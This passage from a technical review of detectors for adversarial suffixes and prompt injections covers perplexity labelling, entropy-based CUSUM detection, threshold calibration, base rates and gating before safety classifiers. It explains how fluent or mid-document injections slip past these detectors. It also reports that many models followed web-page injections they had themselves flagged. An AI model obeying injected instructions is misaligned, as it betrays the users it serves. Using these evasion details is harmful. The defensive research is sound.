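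Because of this penalty, the method misses single substitutions. A lone token in the middle of a text would need a surprisal above 30.8 nats, or a probability below about one in 20 trillion, to be flagged. Neither "dolour" in a film review nor the trigger "cf" is likely to come near that. Lowering λ can catch them, but at λ = 0 the method flags every token with a surprisal above 10.8 nats, including many names and technical terms.

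The penalty also makes the method fill small gaps in flagged runs. A search program often picks some common words, and one of these might have a surprisal of only 4 nats. Flagging it adds 6.8 to the total, but labeling it natural in the middle of a flagged run adds 20 in label-change penalties. The method will therefore flag up to two such words in a row.

### Finding the cheapest labels

A prompt of 100 tokens has 2¹⁰⁰ possible labellings, too many to try. Dynamic programming finds the best one in one pass forward through the tokens and one pass back. At each token, the program keeps only the lowest total penalty so far if that token is labelled natural and the lowest if it is flagged.

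The table shows this for four ordinary tokens followed by four odd ones, again with λ = 10 and µ = 0. All costs are relative to flagging nothing. The first token's surprisal doesn't count for or against flagging, because it is nearly always high when there is no context. Before Hu and colleagues made this change, their method often flagged the first token by mistake.

| Token | Surprisal | Cost of flagging it | Lowest total if natural | Lowest total if flagged |
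|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | not counted | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 6.8 | 0 | 6.8 |
| 3 | 3 | 7.8 | 0 | 14.6 |
| 4 | 5 | 5.8 | 0 | 15.8 |
| 5 | 14 | −3.2 | 0 | 6.8 |
| 6 | 14 | −3.2 | 0 | 3.6 |
| 7 | 14 | −3.2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 8 | 14 | −3.2 | 0 | −2.8 |

The program can flag token 5 by continuing a flagged run from token 4, where the total is already 15.8, or by starting a new run from a natural token 4, where the total is 0, and adding the penalty of 10. Starting a new run gives the lower total, 10 − 3.2 = 6.8. At token 8, the flagged total of −2.8 is below the natural total of 0, so the program labels the last token adversarial. Tracing its choices back gives a run from token 5 to token 8. If the message had ended at token 7, the flagged total would have been 0.4 and the natural total 0, so the program would have flagged nothing.

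The detector can also give probabilities instead of yes-or-no labels. It treats each labelling's score as a negative log-probability, then adds up the probabilities of all labellings in which a given token is adversarial. In the example, the probability is 91% for token 5, at least 94% for each of the last three tokens and 0.3% for token 4. The probability that the message has no adversarial tokens is 5.5%. These values show where the boundary is uncertain, and a system could use them to decide whether to cut at token 5 or ask for a second check.

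For one attacked request, Hu and colleagues report a probability of 9.8 × 10⁻²⁸ that it contains no adversarial text. This is the model's posterior probability, though they call it a p-value, and its reliability depends on how well the model's two explanations, natural text as predicted by GPT-2 and random printable tokens, cover the actual input. A list of part numbers might fit the random-token explanation better, in which case it would get a tiny probability too. The default value of µ is −1, which favours flagging. It makes a fully adversarial 12-token message e¹², or about 160,000, times as probable as a fully natural one before the tokens are considered. The evidence from 12 ordinary tokens easily outweighs this, but a one-token message such as "yes" provides no evidence, because the first token doesn't count. The formula would flag that message, so a builder needs a separate rule for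 very short messages.

### Results on 107 attacks

The test used 107 requests with GCG suffixes and 107 without. The detector classified all 214 correctly with each of the eight language models that supplied the probabilities, from the smallest GPT-2 to Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters. The smallest GPT-2 has 124 million parameters and needs less than one gigabyte of memory, so the detector can run on an ordinary processor.

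This is an easy test, however. Jain and colleagues' filter for whole prompts caught nearly all attacks of the same kind without locating the inserted text. The clean requests were short English sentences such as "Outline a plan to steal from a charity or nonprofit organization", with none of the code, web addresses or foreign words that cause false alarms in practice. Even for this kind of text, zero false alarms among 107 requests is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to nearly 3%.

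The token scores are a better test of what the method adds, but they differ between versions of the paper. In the first version, the token F1 was 0.70 and the IoU was 0.54, and the token scores were identical to four digits for all eight models. This is very hard to believe, because GPT-2 and Llama 2 split text into different tokens, so even the number of tokens to label would differ. The evaluation may have used one model's output for all eight rows, but Hu and colleagues do not explain the identical scores.

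The 2024 revision replaced these figures with scores that differ between models. With the smallest GPT-2 and the default settings of λ = 20 and µ = −1, token precision is 0.89, recall 0.98, F1 0.94 and IoU 0.88. At these rates, the method would mark about 22 tokens for a 20-token suffix, including nearly the whole suffix and about two tokens of the request.

The revision also reports results with λ and µ tuned for each model. Token F1 then rises to 0.98 for all four sizes of GPT-2 and to more than 0.998 for the Llama 2 models. Hu and colleagues tried 861 combinations per model and kept the one with the highest IoU; the best λ ranged from about 6 to 20. They don't mention using separate prompts for tuning, so the F1 scores are probably somewhat too high, though tuning two parameters can't overfit 107 prompts by very much.

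The revised figures are more plausible and should replace the old ones. They still cover only one attack method, and in all the printed examples the inserted text is at the end, where marking it takes only one label change. With the default settings, a run of tokens at 14 nats must be at least five tokens long to be detected at the end of a text, and at least ten in the middle.

The assumption about the attacker also makes the threshold for flagging text very high. The method flags a run of tokens only if it averages more than 10.8 nats per token, a perplexity of about 50,000 (with the default µ, 9.8 nats and about 18,000). It would not flag any of a 25-token suffix that averages 9 nats, even though that is far above NVIDIA's perplexity threshold. GCG suffixes evidently exceed the method's threshold under GPT-2, since the detector found 98% of their tokens, but a suffix in readable English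 would not. Hu and colleagues list as limitations the assumptions that adversarial text has high perplexity and that it comes in sequences, and they expect the method to need revision if attackers change how they generate text.

### Accumulating small rises in entropy

Suffixes that read as ordinary language require a more sensitive detector. CPD Online, which Alshaalan and Rodrigues presented at a machine learning conference in 2026, is named after changepoint detection, the statistical problem of finding when a series of measurements starts to behave differently. It measures the entropy of the model's prediction for each token of the user's message.

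A search program has to find tokens that both read naturally and push the model towards a forbidden answer. It has more tokens to choose from where many continuations are plausible, so a fluent suffix may keep the entropy slightly above normal for a long stretch without containing any token that looks strange.

To decide what is normal, the detector uses the system prompt, which is the company's standing instructions. This text is the same for every request. The detector takes the median m of its entropies and then the median distance d of the entropies from m. Each entropy H in the user's message becomes

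Z = (H − m) / (1.4826 × d).

The constant makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation when the data follow a normal distribution. If a very short system prompt had entropies of 1.0, 1.5, 2.0, 2.5 and 4.0, the median would be 2.0, the distances from it would be 1.0, 0.5, 0, 0.5 and 2.0, and d would be 0.5. A user token with an entropy of 3.5 would then have a Z of 2.0. Because the calculation uses medians, one extreme value in the system prompt has little effect. For example, changing the 4.0 to 6.0 would leave the median, d and Z the same.

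The detector then keeps a running total,

W = max(0, W + Z − k),

which starts at zero and never falls below it. The constant k, called the slack, is an amount that the detector subtracts at every token, and the main experiments set it to zero. The detector raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold h. This rule, known as CUSUM, goes back to a 1954 paper by E. S. Page on continuous inspection. A single high value raises W only briefly, because the following low values bring it down again, while a lasting rise keeps adding to it.

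The detector estimates that the suffix starts immediately after the last token at which W was zero. The table shows a short stream with k = 0 and h = 3.5.

| Token | Z | W |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 3 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 3.7 |

The detector raises an alarm at token 6. W was last zero at token 3, so the detector estimates that the insertion began at token 4. No single value is remarkable, since the highest is only 1.5 standard deviations above normal.

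The onset estimate is sensitive to the Z values just before the change. If token 3 had a Z of −0.2 instead of −0.4, W would fall only to 0.1 and would reach 3.8 at token 6. The alarm would come at the same place, but the last zero would be at token 1, so the detector would place the onset at token 2, even though the rise still begins at token 4. The signal also lags by one token, because the entropy at a position depends only on the tokens before it, so the first token of a suffix can't affect the entropy until the next position.

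Real thresholds are much higher than 3.5. Alshaalan and Rodrigues report an h of 43.9 for LLaMA-2-7B. If Z averages 1 over a suffix, W takes 44 tokens to reach h. A 20-token suffix would need an average Z of about 2.2, and a ten-token injected instruction about 4.4. The detector can therefore find a weak signal only if it continues for many tokens.

### Results on perplexity-matched prompts

The benchmark is the set of perplexity-matched prompts on which windowed filters did poorly. Its 1,012 attacks per model come from GCG (200), AdvPrompter (312), BEAST (100), AutoDAN (200) and AutoDAN-HGA (200). AutoDAN and AdvPrompter are designed to produce readable suffixes, and some of the GCG suffixes also target LLaMA Guard, a safety classifier. Half of the 1,012 legitimate prompts are multilingual questions, and the other half are English instructions. Alshaalan and Rodrigues matched the perplexities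 of the legitimate prompts to those of the AutoDAN, AdvPrompter and BEAST attacks.

They tested six models, setting each threshold on four fifths of the data and scoring the remaining fifth. The next table compares CPD Online with windowed perplexity. For each model, the windowed perplexity result uses the window size with the best F1 out of 1, 5, 10, 15 and 20 tokens.

| Model | Best window size | F1, window | F1, CPD Online | AUROC, window | AUROC, CPD Online |
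|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 15 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 10 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Vicuna-7B | 1 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Vicuna-13B | 10 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 10 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.91 |

Flagging every prompt would give an F1 of 0.67, so only scores above that are useful. CPD Online has a clear lead on the two LLaMA models. On the other four, it leads by between 0.001 and 0.06, but its F1 varied between fifths of the data with a standard deviation of 0.08 to 0.11, so its advantage on those models is uncertain.

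F1 also doesn't show how many legitimate prompts the detector flags. For LLaMA-2-7B, 79.6% of the prompts that CPD Online flagged were attacks. Together with an F1 of 0.82, this implies that it caught about 85% of the attacks and flagged about 22% of the legitimate prompts. By the same calculation, the 15-token window caught about 84% of the attacks and flagged about 42% of the legitimate prompts. CPD Online thus roughly halves the false alarms at about the same detection rate, but it would still block more than one in five legitimate prompts of this difficult kind. It is better suited to choosing which prompts to send to a slower classifier, which Alshaalan and Rodrigues also tried.

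The difficulty of the benchmark explains part of the high rate. CPD Online reached an F1 of 0.98 on attack data that came with another detector, SPD. When Alshaalan and Rodrigues replaced the legitimate prompts with ones of higher perplexity than the attacks, CPD Online's average F1 over the six models stayed at about 0.82, while the best window's fell from 0.77 to 0.74. They set new thresholds each time, so this doesn't show that one fixed threshold would still work if the traffic changed.

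Another test left out one family of attacks when setting the threshold, then measured detection on that family. This is closer to what a builder faces, since nobody knows which method the next attacker will use. With k = 0, CPD Online had an average F1 of 0.45 to 0.49, depending on how many families were included, and the windowed filter had 0.47 to 0.51. These values are low partly because each test set had only 100 to 312 attacks against 1,012 legitimate prompts. But both detectors were tested on the same mix, and CPD Online no longer had the higher F1. The comparison somewhat favors the windowed filter, because its score uses the best window size for each test, which a builder couldn't know beforehand.

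### Where the alarms fell

Alshaalan and Rodrigues also use the 79.6% figure as a measure of location. Using the threshold that gave the best F1 for LLaMA-2-7B, they sorted every prompt that triggered a detector by where its alarms fell.

| Detector | Only before the suffix | Before and inside it | Only inside the suffix | Legitimate prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPD Online | 0% | 0% | 79.6% | 20.5% |
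| 1-token window | 1.6% | 12.9% | 46.3% | 39.3% |
| 5-token window | 0.1% | 23.0% | 39.5% | 37.4% |
| 10-token window | 0% | 36.1% | 24.0% | 39.9% |
| 15-token window | 0% | 27.6% | 38.7% | 33.7% |
| 20-token window | 0% | 37.9% | 17.0% | 45.1% |

A detector can increase its percentage of alarms inside the suffix either by placing alarms more accurately or by raising fewer false alarms on legitimate prompts. Among attacked prompts that triggered an alarm, CPD Online raised alarms only inside the suffix 100% of the time, compared with 31% to 76% for the windows.

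This is less impressive than it sounds because every suffix in the benchmark is at the end of the message, so a late alarm always falls inside the suffix. A program that raised every alarm on the last token of the prompt would also get 100%. CPD Online tends to alarm late because W takes time to reach a threshold as high as 43.9. A window can instead begin a few tokens before the suffix and end inside it. It is then counted under "Before and inside it", even though it has located the boundary to within the window's length.

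A system that removes the suffix needs the estimated onset rather than the alarm. Alshaalan and Rodrigues give a rule for estimating the onset but don't report its error, such as the average number of tokens between the estimated and true onsets. The conference poster describes the last zero more modestly, as a "drift-onset marker". Hu and colleagues' token scores measure location directly, but on much easier attacks, so the two sets of results can't be compared.

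### Accumulation matters more than the signal

CPD Online uses entropy where windowed perplexity uses surprisal, and it accumulates evidence instead of averaging it over a window. To separate the effects of these two differences, Alshaalan and Rodrigues tried all four combinations on LLaMA-2-7B, with a one-token window as the alternative to accumulation.

| | F1, surprisal | F1, entropy | AUROC, surprisal | AUROC, entropy |
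|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulated | 0.874 | 0.818 | 0.918 | 0.878 |
| One-token window | 0.734 | 0.699 | 0.783 | 0.706 |

Accumulation raises F1 by 0.14 for surprisal and 0.12 for entropy. Entropy, the method's most distinctive component, does worse than surprisal in both rows, so it contributes nothing to the improvement over windows and makes the method slightly weaker on this model. Longer windows don't change these results, since the best, at 15 tokens, had an F1 of 0.737 for surprisal.

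One reason may be that an attacker's search program sometimes picks a token that is unlikely in its context. This immediately raises the surprisal at that position, but not the entropy. Alshaalan and Rodrigues kept entropy because they consider the system prompt a suitable baseline for it and not for surprisal. It isn't obvious why, since the tokens of a system prompt have surprisals too. For a builder with access to both, surprisal is at least worth trying.

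The two detectors also use similar rules. The highest value of W equals the largest total of Z − k over any unbroken run of tokens. The method of Hu and colleagues flags a run in the middle of a text when the total of surprisal minus 10.8 (for µ = 0) exceeds 2λ, which is the same rule applied to surprisal, with a slack of 10.8 nats and a threshold of 2λ. In practice, they differ mostly in the slack. With a slack of 10.8 nats, the total never accumulates over ordinary text, but it doesn't accumulate over a fluent suffix either. CPD Online subtracts only the normal level of the system prompt, so the total can accumulate over a fluent suffix, but also over ordinary text slightly above that level.

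### Long prompts and the choice of slack

With k = 0, even text at exactly the normal level can cause an alarm if it is long enough. If the values of Z were independent, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, W would grow roughly with the square root of the number of tokens. Its chance of reaching 43.9 would be negligible in 100 tokens, about 30% in 1,000 and over 90% in 5,000. In real text, each token's entropy depends on its neighbours, which would usually make long excursions more common. As with windowed perplexity, a threshold that works for short questions is therefore unlikely to work for long documents.

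A positive slack solves this by making W tend to drift back to zero in normal text. But it made detection worse in the benchmark, where the average F1 over the six models was 0.77 with k = 0.5, 0.81 with k = 0 and 0.85 with k = −0.5. Alshaalan and Rodrigues point out that the standard theory of CUSUM doesn't cover a negative slack, and they report it only as a variant.

The negative slack could have helped for at least two reasons. First, users' messages may have lower entropy than the system prompt, in which case the slack merely corrects the baseline. Second, part of the detector's success could come from prompt length alone. With k = −0.5, every token at the normal level adds half a point to W, so W grows with the length of the prompt. An attacked prompt is a request plus a suffix and may well be longer than a typical question, and the legitimate prompts matched the attacks in perplexity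 but not in length. A benchmark matched on both would show whether length contributed.

### Insertions in the middle of a document

Neither detector has published results on text hidden in the middle of an email or web page. Alshaalan and Rodrigues restrict their claims to suffixes that an attacker appends to a user's message, and leave text at the start of a prompt and injections through retrieved documents to future work. They also list other limits. Successive entropies are not independent and are not the likelihood ratios that CUSUM theory requires, so its guarantees of fast detection and few false alarms don't apply. The detector needs the probabilities of all possible next tokens, which many commercial services don't provide. It also needs a sample of legitimate traffic to set the threshold, and a new sample when the traffic changes. An attacker who knows about the detector could try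 to find suffixes that keep the entropy steady.

CPD Online as published also doesn't identify where an insertion in the middle ends. After the attacker's text stops, Z returns to around zero, but W stays high because nothing brings it down quickly. A system that can wait for the whole document could mark the end where W is highest and the beginning at the token after W was last zero before that point. These two points mark the run with the largest total. The labelling method needs no such addition because it always returns both boundaries, but it incurs a penalty for a second label change.

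An injected instruction in good English is difficult for both methods. If a recipe contains an instruction to forward the user's messages, surprisal is probably high for the first word or two of the instruction, returns to normal because each later word follows naturally from the one before, and rises again when the recipe resumes. Neither peak would be long enough to outweigh the labelling method's penalty for changing labels, and accumulated entropy might not rise at all. The peaks mark the boundaries that a system needs to cut the insertion out, but a detector built to ignore isolated peaks discards them.

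## Setting the threshold and deciding what follows an alarm

A context score only ranks inputs from ordinary to strange. The builder has to decide how strange an input must be to raise an alarm, and what the system does after an alarm. Both decisions depend mainly on legitimate inputs, because legitimate inputs far outnumber attacks in most systems.

### Calibrating on legitimate traffic

Calibration means choosing the threshold from the scores of legitimate inputs.

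1. Collect several thousand inputs from the system that the detector will protect, and score exactly what the detector will score, such as a user's message or a retrieved page.
2. Read the highest-scoring inputs and remove any real attacks.
3. Divide the rest by language, domain and length.
4. Decide what share of legitimate inputs the system can afford to flag.
5. In each group, sort the scores and set the threshold so that only this share exceeds it. With 5,000 inputs and a 1% rate, 50 inputs should score above the threshold.
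6. Check the rate on inputs collected later, and repeat the procedure when the traffic or the scoring model changes.

Skipping the second step makes the threshold too high. If 20 of the 5,000 inputs are unnoticed attacks with the highest scores, only 30 legitimate inputs exceed the threshold. The actual false positive rate is then 0.6% instead of 1%, and more attacks pass.

Small samples make the threshold unreliable. *Diffusion Language Models for Perplexity-Aware Black-Box Attacks* (2026) calibrates a perplexity filter on 735 real user prompts at false-alarm rates of 1% and 5%. At 1%, only about seven prompts exceed the threshold, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 2% by chance. If the sample has only 100 prompts in a given language, that is too few to set a 1% threshold for that language, because the threshold would depend entirely on the single highest-perplexity prompt.

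The third step matters because the perplexity of ordinary text varies by subject. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) measures the perplexity of passages that a question-answering system might retrieve. Legitimate passages averaged 13.3 in a general-knowledge collection and 20.1 in a financial one, where the standard deviation was 13.9. Attack passages in the financial collection averaged 11.4, and a randomly chosen attack passage scored higher than a randomly chosen legitimate one 20% of the time. Flagging low perplexity instead would catch many of these attacks, but would also flag the most fluent legitimate passages.

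A perplexity threshold tested on one kind of input can fail on another. *When Memory Becomes a Vulnerability* (2025) filters requests to image generators using thresholds of 400 and 1,000, the values Alon and Kamfonas tested on chat prompts. At 400, the filter flagged safe prompts about as often as unsafe ones, or more often. At 1,000, it missed over 80% of the unsafe ones.

Attackers can also exploit separate thresholds. If code has a higher threshold than prose, an attacker can make a message look like code. Setting thresholds by language is a problem too, because an injection may not be in the language of its page. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assembled a collection of attacked web pages, mostly from injections found on real sites. In 24.4% of the pages, the injection shared no language with the page, and most of these were English injections on pages in other languages.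 A threshold set for Japanese pages may be too high for an English sentence hidden in one of them, so a windowed detector should choose the threshold by the language of the window.

Some researchers set the threshold differently. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) uses the lowest threshold that lets every original prompt through, much as Jain and colleagues did. *Adversarial Decoding* (2024) sets the threshold to catch 80% of the attack documents, whatever the false positive rate, which was always high for its perplexity filter. Fixing the false positive rate avoids this but leaves recall uncertain. In *From Insight to Exploit*, Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) allowed at most 1% false positives and tested one kind of prompt injection on five collections of text. With Llama-3-70B as the target, a windowed filter missed 7% of the injections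 in one spam collection, 38% in another, and all of them in the collections of hateful messages, toxic comments and political statements, possibly because the clean text in those three already contained stranger passages.

Operators can check the threshold later without labeling every input, because the share of inputs the detector flags is close to its false positive rate as long as attacks are rare. With 10,000 inputs a day and a false positive rate of 1%, about 100 alarms a day are normal, and chance would rarely change the count by more than 30. If there are 200 alarms one day, either the legitimate traffic has changed or an attack is under way, and reading a sample of the alarms should show which.

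### Why the threshold with the best F1 misleads

Many papers choose the threshold that gives the highest F1 on a test set with as many attacks as legitimate inputs. F1 can be written as

F1 = 2 × attacks caught / (inputs flagged + attacks present).

Flagging one more input adds 1 to the denominator of F1 and, if the input has probability p of being an attack, an average of 2p to the numerator. This raises F1 whenever p is greater than half the current F1. On a balanced test, where flagging everything scores 0.67, an input is worth flagging if its probability of being an attack is above about a third. If the detector provides no information, every input has a probability of one half, so the best policy is to flag them all.

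Alshaalan and Rodrigues saw this when they tested a windowed filter on legitimate prompts chosen to have higher perplexity than the attacks, and reset the threshold to maximize F1. With a 15-token window, the filter caught every attack but also flagged 99% of the legitimate prompts. Its AUROC was still 0.67, so the score contained some information that was lost at this threshold.

The choice of threshold matters for good detectors too. Chen and colleagues trained a small classifier, BrowseSafe-Guard, to recognise injections in web pages, and reported results at two thresholds. The table shows the results for pages converted to Markdown, a plain-text format. The recall and the last row are calculated from the published rates.

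| | Default threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| F1 on a balanced test | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Recall | 94% | 84% |
| False positive rate | 7.4% | 0.9% |
| Precision if one page in 1,000 is attacked | 1.3% | 8.7% |

The default threshold has a slightly higher F1 score. When attacks are rare, the stricter threshold raises about an eighth as many false alarms and still catches most attacks.

### Base rates

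The base rate is the share of inputs that are attacks. If it is b,

precision = b × recall / (b × recall + (1 − b) × false positive rate).

Alshaalan and Rodrigues built a stream of 17,297 prompts in which 724, or 4.2%, were attacks. A detector with 90% recall and a 10% false positive rate would catch about 652 of the attacks but also flag about 1,657 of the 16,573 legitimate prompts, so only 28% of its alarms would be right.

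If one input in 10,000 is an attack, even a detector with a false positive rate of 0.5% will raise mostly false alarms. At 90% recall, it would catch 90 of the 100 attacks in a million inputs and raise about 5,000 false alarms, for a precision of about 2%. For half of its alarms to be right, its false positive rate would have to be about 0.009%. To be reasonably confident of a rate that low, a builder would need to test the detector on about 33,000 legitimate inputs without a single false alarm.

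The true base rate is usually unknown. Alshaalan and Rodrigues chose 4.2% to resemble the share of toxic and unsafe inputs in large chat logs, which they put at 3% to 10%. Most of those inputs are probably plain requests for something forbidden, so suffixes made by a search program are likely to be much rarer.

Data collected for BrowseSafe++ show how low precision can be in practice. A deployed browsing assistant had used an LLM-based classifier and a list of suspicious patterns to screen the pages it read. After removing duplicates, Chen and colleagues had about 1.09 million candidate pages, including every page the classifier had flagged and a daily sample of the pattern matches. Three models then voted twice each on whether a page contained a working injection. Only 58,036 pages, or 5.3%, got the required four votes out of six.

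### Which legitimate inputs raise alarms

Measured false alarm rates for particular kinds of text are scarce. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* gives no separate rate for the code, web addresses and mathematics it warns about. There seem to be no published rates for names, misspellings, dialects or second-language writing under a context score, so a builder can only reason about these from how the scores work.

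Unfamiliar names should raise surprisal, as misspellings such as "goodd" do. A dialect written as people speak it has many spellings that are rare in a model's training text, and each may raise surprisal as a typing error would. Second-language writing could have higher or lower surprisal, because grammatical mistakes raise it but a small vocabulary and familiar phrases lower it.

Speech transcripts are especially difficult because a context score cannot distinguish a voice assistant's recognition errors from an attacker's substitutions. Modern recognisers make fewer errors than those Inkpen and Désilets used, but each remaining error can cause a false alarm.

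The evidence on how false alarms vary by language is mostly indirect. Alshaalan and Rodrigues don't report false alarms by language, although their main benchmark is partly multilingual. In a related test, they left out Swahili and Finnish to avoid extreme effects of tokenisation. That makes sense in an experiment, but a public service can't leave out its Swahili speakers, who may be among the people it flags most often. Alshaalan and Rodrigues recommend auditing false positive rates across languages and domains.

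A builder who looks only at the overall false-alarm rate can miss such differences. Suppose a service receives 9,000 messages in English and 1,000 in other languages, and its detector raises 100 false alarms. The overall rate is 1%. If 90 of the alarms are for messages in other languages, the rate is 9% for those messages and about 0.1% for English ones.

The error rates of slower, LLM-based detectors also depend on the kind of text. Sultana and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B whether texts were adversarial. In their tests of subtle rewrites, the models wrongly flagged 21% to 32% of unaltered hateful or toxic messages, but at most 11% of unaltered spam. They also missed at least 92% of the rewritten texts. The models may have been flagging offensive content instead of signs of tampering. If so, people who quote abuse to report it would be especially likely to trigger false alarms.

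Ordinary web pages also cause false alarms because they are full of legitimate instructions, such as button labels and help text. When Chen and colleagues asked models to find injections, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra flagged 14% to 15% of clean pages, depending on the page format, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 4% to 5%. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged 67% to 71%.

### Responses to an alarm

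Deleting flagged words, as ONION does, did little harm to classifiers, but a request to an LLM may depend on the deleted word. If a pet owner asks about the side effects of meloxicam and the detector deletes the drug's name, the model will answer a different question, and the owner may not notice. If the detector finds only part of an injection, the rest may still work after the deletion.

If the system refuses a flagged input, the user at least learns that something has happened. Chen and colleagues tested refusals on 1,024 browsing tasks, using BrowseSafe-Guard to check each page before Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite read it. If the detector flagged a page, the model received a notice instead. The detector blocked 94.5% of the pages with the original injections, and attack success fell from 4.0% to 1.4%. It also blocked 6.9% of clean pages, and the share of tasks completed on clean pages fell from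 97.9% to 91.2%.

Whether blocking is worthwhile depends on the base rate of attacks and the harm they do. At these rates, if one in 1,000 tasks involves an attacked page, blocking would prevent about 26 successful attacks per million tasks and cause about 66,000 legitimate tasks to fail. A successful attack would have to do roughly 2,500 times as much harm as a failed task to justify this. Blocking does better against an attacker who can revise an injection up to 64 times, because the detector then lowered attack success from 93.6% to 84.2%. That would prevent about 94 successful attacks, with about 700 legitimate tasks failing for each attack prevented.

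Blocking a page can help the attacker. Of the 862 attacks that succeeded despite the detector, 14 succeeded on pages it had blocked, including some meant to disrupt the task. Someone who wants an assistant to ignore a rival's product page could post gibberish in its reviews so that the detector blocks the page.

**Asking the user.** The system can show the suspicious passage and ask whether to continue. This works best for retrieved text, where the user is the likely victim and knows what the task was. It is useless against a jailbreak, because the person answering is the attacker. Each question takes only a moment to answer, but at a precision of 2%, 49 of every 50 are false alarms. Users will probably learn to click "continue" without reading, and may do so when the alarm is real. If the detector misses an attack, the user sees no warning and may trust the result more because of that.

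**Rewriting the input.** Another model can paraphrase the message to try to break the attack. Sultana and colleagues found that paraphrasing stopped 0% to 40% of their attacks that used subtle rewrites, depending on the text and the model, and up to 88.5% of the cruder injections. After a false alarm, the model receives text the user didn't write. Paraphrasing also tends to soften hateful messages, so a hate speech detector that receives the paraphrase may miss them.

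### Models that follow what they can detect

BrowseSafe++ provides evidence that a model cannot be relied on to ignore an injection it can recognise, which is a reason to keep these measures. Chen and colleagues gave fifteen models each attacked page twice, once in a detection test that asked whether the page contained an injection, and once with a legitimate task to carry out using the page. The models followed the injection in 11,035 cases, and in 8,182 of them (74%) the same model had flagged the page in the detection test.

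Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on 19.7% of pages, compared with 2.0% for GPT-5.5 and 1.6% for GPT-6 Astra. Llama 3.1 8B usually missed the injection, and on 19.0% of pages it followed an injection it had missed.

The published accuracy and false positive rates imply that the fifteen models flagged about 78% of all attacked pages on average, so they recognised the injections they followed (74%) nearly as often as injections in general. The comparison is rough because some models account for many more of the followed injections than others, but it suggests that being able to recognise an injection gave a model little protection while it was working on a task.

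The judge, GPT-5.4, counted an injection as "followed" if the model moved towards the instruction at all, such as by adopting the tone it asked for or attempting an action that the test only simulated. In a separate experiment with a stricter standard, the original injections achieved their full goal on only 0.5% to 4.0% of tasks. Even so, a separate detection call is useful only if the software acts on its result, for example by withholding the page.

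### A gate in front of a slower classifier

The remaining response is to send inputs with suspicious context scores to a slower classifier and let everything else through. Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested this on their stream of 17,297 prompts. They ran CPD Online, their detector of lasting rises in entropy, before LLaMA Guard, Meta's safety classifier, and counted a prompt as an attack only if both flagged it. The table gives results for versions 1 and 2 of LLaMA Guard.

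| | Precision | Recall | Classifier calls saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Guard 1 alone | 0.77 | 0.85 | – |
| with CPD Online as gate | 0.81 | 0.82 | 42.2% |
| with 5-token windows as gate | 0.78 | 0.83 | 18.2% |
| LLaMA Guard 2 alone | 0.81 | 0.67 | – |
| with CPD Online as gate | 0.81 | 0.65 | 33.8% |
| with 10-token windows as gate | 0.81 | 0.66 | 13.5% |

The savings depend heavily on how one picks the gate's threshold. Alshaalan and Rodrigues took all the thresholds whose F1 rounded to the best value, 0.82 for version 1 and 0.73 for version 2, and reported the one that saved the most calls. At the thresholds with the highest exact F1, CPD Online saved only 22.3% of calls for version 1 and 16.7% for version 2. F1 barely differs between the two ways of picking a threshold because its formula excludes legitimate prompts that pass without a flag, which account for most of the saved calls.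 They also appear to have picked the thresholds on the same stream they used for the results, so savings on new traffic could differ.

For version 1, the 42.2% setting saves 7,301 classifier calls at 0.55 seconds each, or about 67 minutes on one graphics processor. The rounded precision and recall imply that it also removes about 45 of the classifier's 184 false alarms but misses about 20 more attacks. The gate still sends about 10,000 prompts to the classifier, including about 56% of the legitimate ones. That would make it useless as an alarm, but it is acceptable as a gate because each legitimate prompt it sends on adds only about half a second of processing.

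A missed attack is more serious, because a prompt that the gate lets through never reaches the classifier. The pair therefore can't catch more attacks than the gate flags. Pratap and colleagues ran a perplexity detector on 3,000 fluently written prompts, 346 of which were successful jailbreaks. It flagged none of the prompts at any of the five thresholds they tested. If that detector had been the gate, none of the jailbreaks would have reached the classifier.

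The classifier can also cancel a correct alarm. *Diffusion Language Models for Perplexity-Aware Black-Box Attacks* studies prompts that make a model produce far too much text. One version of the attack finds unnatural strings, and the perplexity filter flagged all of them at a 1% false positive rate. Llama Guard 3 flagged few of them because their content is harmless. If both detectors must flag a prompt to raise an alarm, the system would let most of these strings through. Raising an alarm when either detector flags a prompt would catch them, but then every prompt has to go to the classifier, which saves no calls, and the system raises the false alarms of both detectors.

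It therefore makes sense to use a gate only for the type of attack it detects well, and to send the classifier a random sample of the prompts that pass. If the sample is 1% of those prompts, the number of attacks the classifier finds in it gives a rough estimate of how many others the gate is missing.

### Access and running cost

Context scores based on a language model require its token probabilities, which is why *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* tests its filter only on Llama-3-8B. Alshaalan and Rodrigues suggest that repeated sampling might estimate uncertainty when a service returns only text, but leave this as an open problem. Sampling would also add computation that CPD Online otherwise avoids.

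Other detectors need both access and computation. Lin and colleagues make many copies of a prompt, hide a few random words in each, and measure how much this changes the model's scores for each token of its answer. If hiding certain words changes the scores far more than usual, those words may be a trigger. Running the copies in parallel with the original prompt shortens the wait, but with 20 copies, the processor still has to handle 21 versions of the prompt.

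A trained classifier needs no access to the protected model and can be cheap to run. Chen and colleagues put the cost of BrowseSafe-Guard at about $0.18 per 1,000 pages on a rented graphics processor, compared with $18.95 to $180.61 for the large commercial models. A gate that avoided 42.2% of the calls would save up to $76 per 1,000 pages with the most expensive model, but less than $0.08 with BrowseSafe-Guard. At that price, a builder can send every page to the classifier, so that it also checks the attacks a gate would miss.

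## Testing against attacks written to read naturally

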